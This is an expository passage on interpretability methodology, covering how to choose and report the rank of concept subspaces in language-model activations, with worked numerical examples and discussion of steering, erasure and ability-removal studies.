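Keeping half of the directions did best on GSM8K, and the 90% rule did best on SVAMP. But the three best SVAMP scores were within one point of each other, and the standard deviations between runs were as large as 4.6 points. The results give some reason to avoid the largest subspaces, but they don't show which threshold is best.

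The bottom half raised GSM8K accuracy from 11% to 17%, but training without any projection did equally well, so this gain doesn't show that the bottom half is useful. On SVAMP, the bottom half beat no projection by 5.7 points, though the results without projection varied a lot between runs.

### Effective rank

Effective rank replaces the threshold with a measure of how widely the variance is spread. The entropy-based version divides each squared singular value by the total to get shares p₁, p₂, … and computes

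effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If k directions have equal shares and the rest have none, the effective rank is exactly k. In the example, the shares are 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and so on, their entropy is 1.557, and the effective rank is e^1.557 ≈ 4.7.

Papers that report an effective rank need to specify which version they use. Some papers calculate the shares from the singular values without squaring them, which gives 7.6 for the same data. Another common measure, the participation ratio, divides the square of the total by the sum of the squared entries, giving 10,000/3,080 ≈ 3.2. The stable rank, which Labunets used for refusal, is 100/50 = 2 here.

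None of these numbers gives a natural cutoff. Rounding 4.7 to 5 would keep the fifth direction, whose squared value is 5, and discard the sixth, whose squared value is 4. Effective rank works better for comparing how concentrated two sets of activations are than for choosing which directions to remove.

### Why variance need not track causal importance

Variance measures how much activations differ along a direction. The effect on later layers also depends on how strongly those layers respond to the difference. Suppose the nine squared values above are variances, and a later layer computes a weighted sum of the nine coordinates. It gives the first coordinate a weight of 0.1 and the eighth a weight of 3. Each coordinate contributes its variance times its squared weight to the variance of the output:

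- First direction: 50 × 0.1² = 0.5.
- Eighth direction: 2 × 3² = 18.

Removing the eighth direction would change the output 36 times as much as removing the first, measured by mean squared change. The 80% and 90% rules both discard the eighth direction.

Real networks have many sources of variation, such as topic and position in the text, that may matter little for a particular answer. For example, Jiang removed variance-matched random directions with little effect.

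### Shuffled data and noise thresholds

Even pure noise has a largest singular value, so a researcher may want to know which directions stand out from noise. Horn's parallel analysis, from 1965, compares the data with random data of the same size. A common version shuffles the real data:

1. Compute the singular values of the data.
2. Shuffle each column separately. Every coordinate keeps its own values, but the coordinates no longer vary together.
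3. Compute the singular values again, and repeat the shuffling many times.
4. Keep the leading directions whose real values exceed, say, the 95th percentile of the corresponding shuffled values.

Suppose the 95th percentiles for the first three squared values after shuffling are 24, 19 and 15, and the real values are 50, 20 and 10. The rule keeps two directions because only the first two values exceed their percentiles. With more data, shuffling produces smaller chance correlations, so weaker directions can pass the test. A direction that passes may be too weak to affect the model much, or may be unrelated to the concept.

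*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* used a similar test to find a subspace shared by the middle and late layers of Llama-3.1 70B. The model had to infer words from descriptions. The researchers shuffled the order of the words separately in each layer, so that a row no longer referred to the same word in every layer. After 500 shuffles, they kept every component that was more consistent across layers than 95% of its shuffled counterparts. The resulting subspace had 1,180 of the model's 8,192 dimensions. In the much narrower Qwen2.5-3B, the same rule kept 1,537 of 2,048.

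They also tried other subspace sizes in the 70-billion-parameter model. Patching a 2,048-dimensional subspace restored more of the model's performance than the 1,180-dimensional one, although the larger subspace was less consistent across layers and prompts. The researchers suggest the extra directions are weaker and more dependent on context, but may still be relevant to the task. The test therefore identified what the layers share more than chance would predict, rather than everything the model uses.

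In 2014, Gavish and Donoho derived a noise threshold that needs no shuffling. For a large n × n matrix whose entries contain independent noise with standard deviation σ, they recommend keeping singular values above (4/√3)√n·σ. If the example came from a 9 × 9 matrix with σ = 0.5, the threshold for squared values would be 12, which gives rank 2. When the noise level is unknown, the threshold is about 2.858 times the median singular value. Here that is 6.4, or 41 after squaring, so only the first direction passes. This small example only illustrates the arithmetic, because the theory assumes a large matrix in which most singular values are noise.

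The threshold is designed to reconstruct the underlying data as accurately as possible. Its assumption about noise fits activations poorly, because unrelated variation in activations tends to concentrate in a few directions. For example, if the prompts cover two topics, the difference between the topics may easily pass the threshold.

### Cross-validated task scores

Researchers can use cross-validation to choose the rank that works best for a particular purpose. They divide the prompts into several parts, called folds, find the best rank on all but one fold, and test it on the fold left out. However, many ranks may work almost equally well, in which case small differences between folds determine which one is chosen.

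The steering method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* chose its rank by a vote over three folds. For anger, the vote selected 32 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B, 4 in Qwen3-8B and 2 in Gemma-2-9B. On TruthfulQA, the paper reported the choices for two folds separately, and in Qwen they were 8 and 32, so the choice of prompts alone could change the rank by a factor of four for the same model and concept. The higher rank for anger in Llama therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Llama represents anger in a more complicated way.

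Fixing the rank at 32 for every concept lowered the scores only slightly in those experiments, which suggests that the scores varied little with rank. When that happens, choosing the smallest rank whose score is within one standard error of the best is more stable than choosing the rank with the highest score. If ranks 4, 8 and 32 score 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82 with a standard error of 0.02, this rule selects rank 4 instead of 32.

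After the vote, the researchers chose the steering strength with the highest score, without cross-validating it. Cross-validating one setting doesn't prevent the bias that comes from tuning the others on the test data.

### Removing directions until a refitted probe fails

Another way to choose the rank is to count the directions INLP removes before a refitted probe's accuracy falls to chance. This count can be far larger than the concept requires, as it is for gender in BERT.

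The count can also depend on the limit the researcher sets. For pretrained models, Jiang set it at 256 directions. The average count was 140 for Parity in Pythia-160M, with a standard deviation of 78 across four runs. In the other three combinations of task and model, it was 255 or 256, which mostly reflects the limit. On the bracket task, refitted probes still had average accuracies of 42% and 49% when the procedure stopped. Raising the limit would not necessarily help, because removing 256 random directions already substantially damaged Pythia.

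The original probe cannot replace a refitted one, because its accuracy does not always fall steadily as the rank rises. In one of the models that Punglia and colleagues studied, the original language probe was 92.5% accurate after they removed ten dimensions and 99.5% after they removed 100. Removing some directions can shift the probe's scores towards the wrong language, and removing others may reverse the shift.

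### The point where an effect saturates

The saturation rule increases k until the effect stops changing by more than a set threshold. It is the only one of these rules based directly on how an effect depends on rank, but it requires choosing both the threshold and how far to increase k.

Many curves have no obvious bend, so the chosen rank depends on the threshold. *Beyond Language* (2026) measured how closely the similarities between activations inside a subspace followed the concepts they represented. In Llama-3.1-8B, this score was 0.265 with one dimension, 0.354 with five, 0.366 with eight and 0.374 with 17, the highest rank tested. The smallest tested rank that reaches 90% of the final score is 5, compared with 8 for 95% and 14 for 99%. The score describes the representation, not the model's behaviour, but a behavioural curve that rises gradually would create the same problem.

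An effect can also become weaker at higher ranks. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, tried to remove one ability at a time from Llama-3.2-1B by changing its weights. To each of the weight matrices they edited, they added a low-rank update

ΔW = (α/r)BA,

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the scale. They trained A and B to make correct and incorrect answers equally likely, while penalising changes to how the model processed ordinary text. Here the rank r describes each weight update, not a subspace of activations. The table shows how much accuracy fell, in percentage points. The identification task is the one where the model has to complete sentences such as "John gave a bottle of milk to".

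| Rank | Translation | Common sense | Identification | Moral reasoning | Analogies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3 | 28 | 44 | 34 | 25.8 |
| 2 | 20 | 21 | 43 | 28 | 20 | 26.4 |
| 4 | 13 | 3 | 25 | 31 | 27 | 19.8 |
| 8 | 15 | 3 | 25 | 28 | 20 | 18.2 |

Rank 2 was the most consistent, with a drop of at least 20 points on every task. Rank 1 had the largest drops on moral reasoning and analogies but almost no effect on common sense. Ranks 4 and 8 removed less on average. Side effects were small at every rank. The average score on other tasks fell by at most three points, and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by at most 0.22 from 11.1.

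Fu and colleagues' results show that a measured effect does not always grow with rank. They take the weaker removal at higher ranks as support for their view that abilities occupy low-dimensional subspaces, but it is weak evidence about the dimension of an ability. A rank-eight update can reproduce any rank-two update by leaving the extra rows and columns at zero, so the weaker removal must come from how the updates were trained, not from a lack of capacity.

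One possible cause is the factor α/r. If α stayed at its usual value of 16, the factor fell from 16 at rank 1 to 2 at rank 8, which could have slowed training at higher ranks. The paper does not report whether α changed. Rank 2 was also the default in the other experiments, so the remaining settings may have suited it best. Each task had only about 20 to 40 test questions, so a difference of a few points may come from a single question.

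### How to report a rank

No rule can recover "the dimension of a concept" in general, because the phrase has several meanings. Researchers can still report a rank in a way that lets readers check the conclusion. Each of the following steps guards against a different mistake.

1. Fix the claim first. "Language has ten dimensions" could mean that a probe needs ten, that erasure removes ten, or that steering works best with ten. Deciding in advance protects the meaning of the number, so that a rank chosen for variance does not become evidence about what the model needs.
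2. Choose the rank on separate data. This protects the claim that an intervention works on new inputs.
3. Show the effect at every rank tested, next to random and variance-matched controls of the same rank. The full curve protects against a conclusion that holds at only one rank, and the controls protect the claim that the effect is specific to the concept.
4. Refit the probe after each ablation. This protects the conclusion that a model does not need a concept, which would be unfounded if the concept were still readable.
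5. Measure collateral damage, including fluency, other abilities and nearby concepts. This protects the conclusion that a model does need a concept, since a large ablation may simply have broken the model. It also protects claims that two concepts are separate.
6. Repeat the analysis with a second estimator. This protects claims about the concept's dimension from being facts about one method.

Separate data matter most when a researcher tries many settings. Punglia and colleagues, for example, tried 37 edits, and only three improved joint accuracy. Related inputs also need to stay in the same fold. When training their probes, Punglia and colleagues kept all 11 translations of a problem together, so no probe was trained on a problem in one language and tested on it in another.

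Their experiment also shows why random controls are not enough. Removing ten high-variance directions, found without language labels, lowered the original language probe's accuracy to between 19% and 36% in three of the models, about as much as removing the language subspace did. Removing random directions had no effect, so a comparison with them alone would have suggested that the damage was specific to the language subspace.

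A researcher can build a variance-matched control by drawing random subspaces from the span of the leading principal components and keeping those that contain about as much variance as the concept subspace. Several draws are needed to show how much the effect varies. *H-Probes* compared its subspace with the top principal components of two sets of activations, one from all of the model's written reasoning and one from only the tokens that named points in the tree. Such controls can be too strict, because the high-variance directions may also contain the concept. In activations from 11 languages, for example, much of the variance is likely to come from differences between the languages.

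A second estimator can give a similar rank, or a similar curve across layers, without finding the same subspace. Punglia and colleagues estimated language subspaces in two ways and measured how much of the difference between translations each subspace contained. The two sets of measurements had correlations of about 0.99 across layers, but they note that this does not show that the subspaces align. The principal angles between the subspaces would test that directly.
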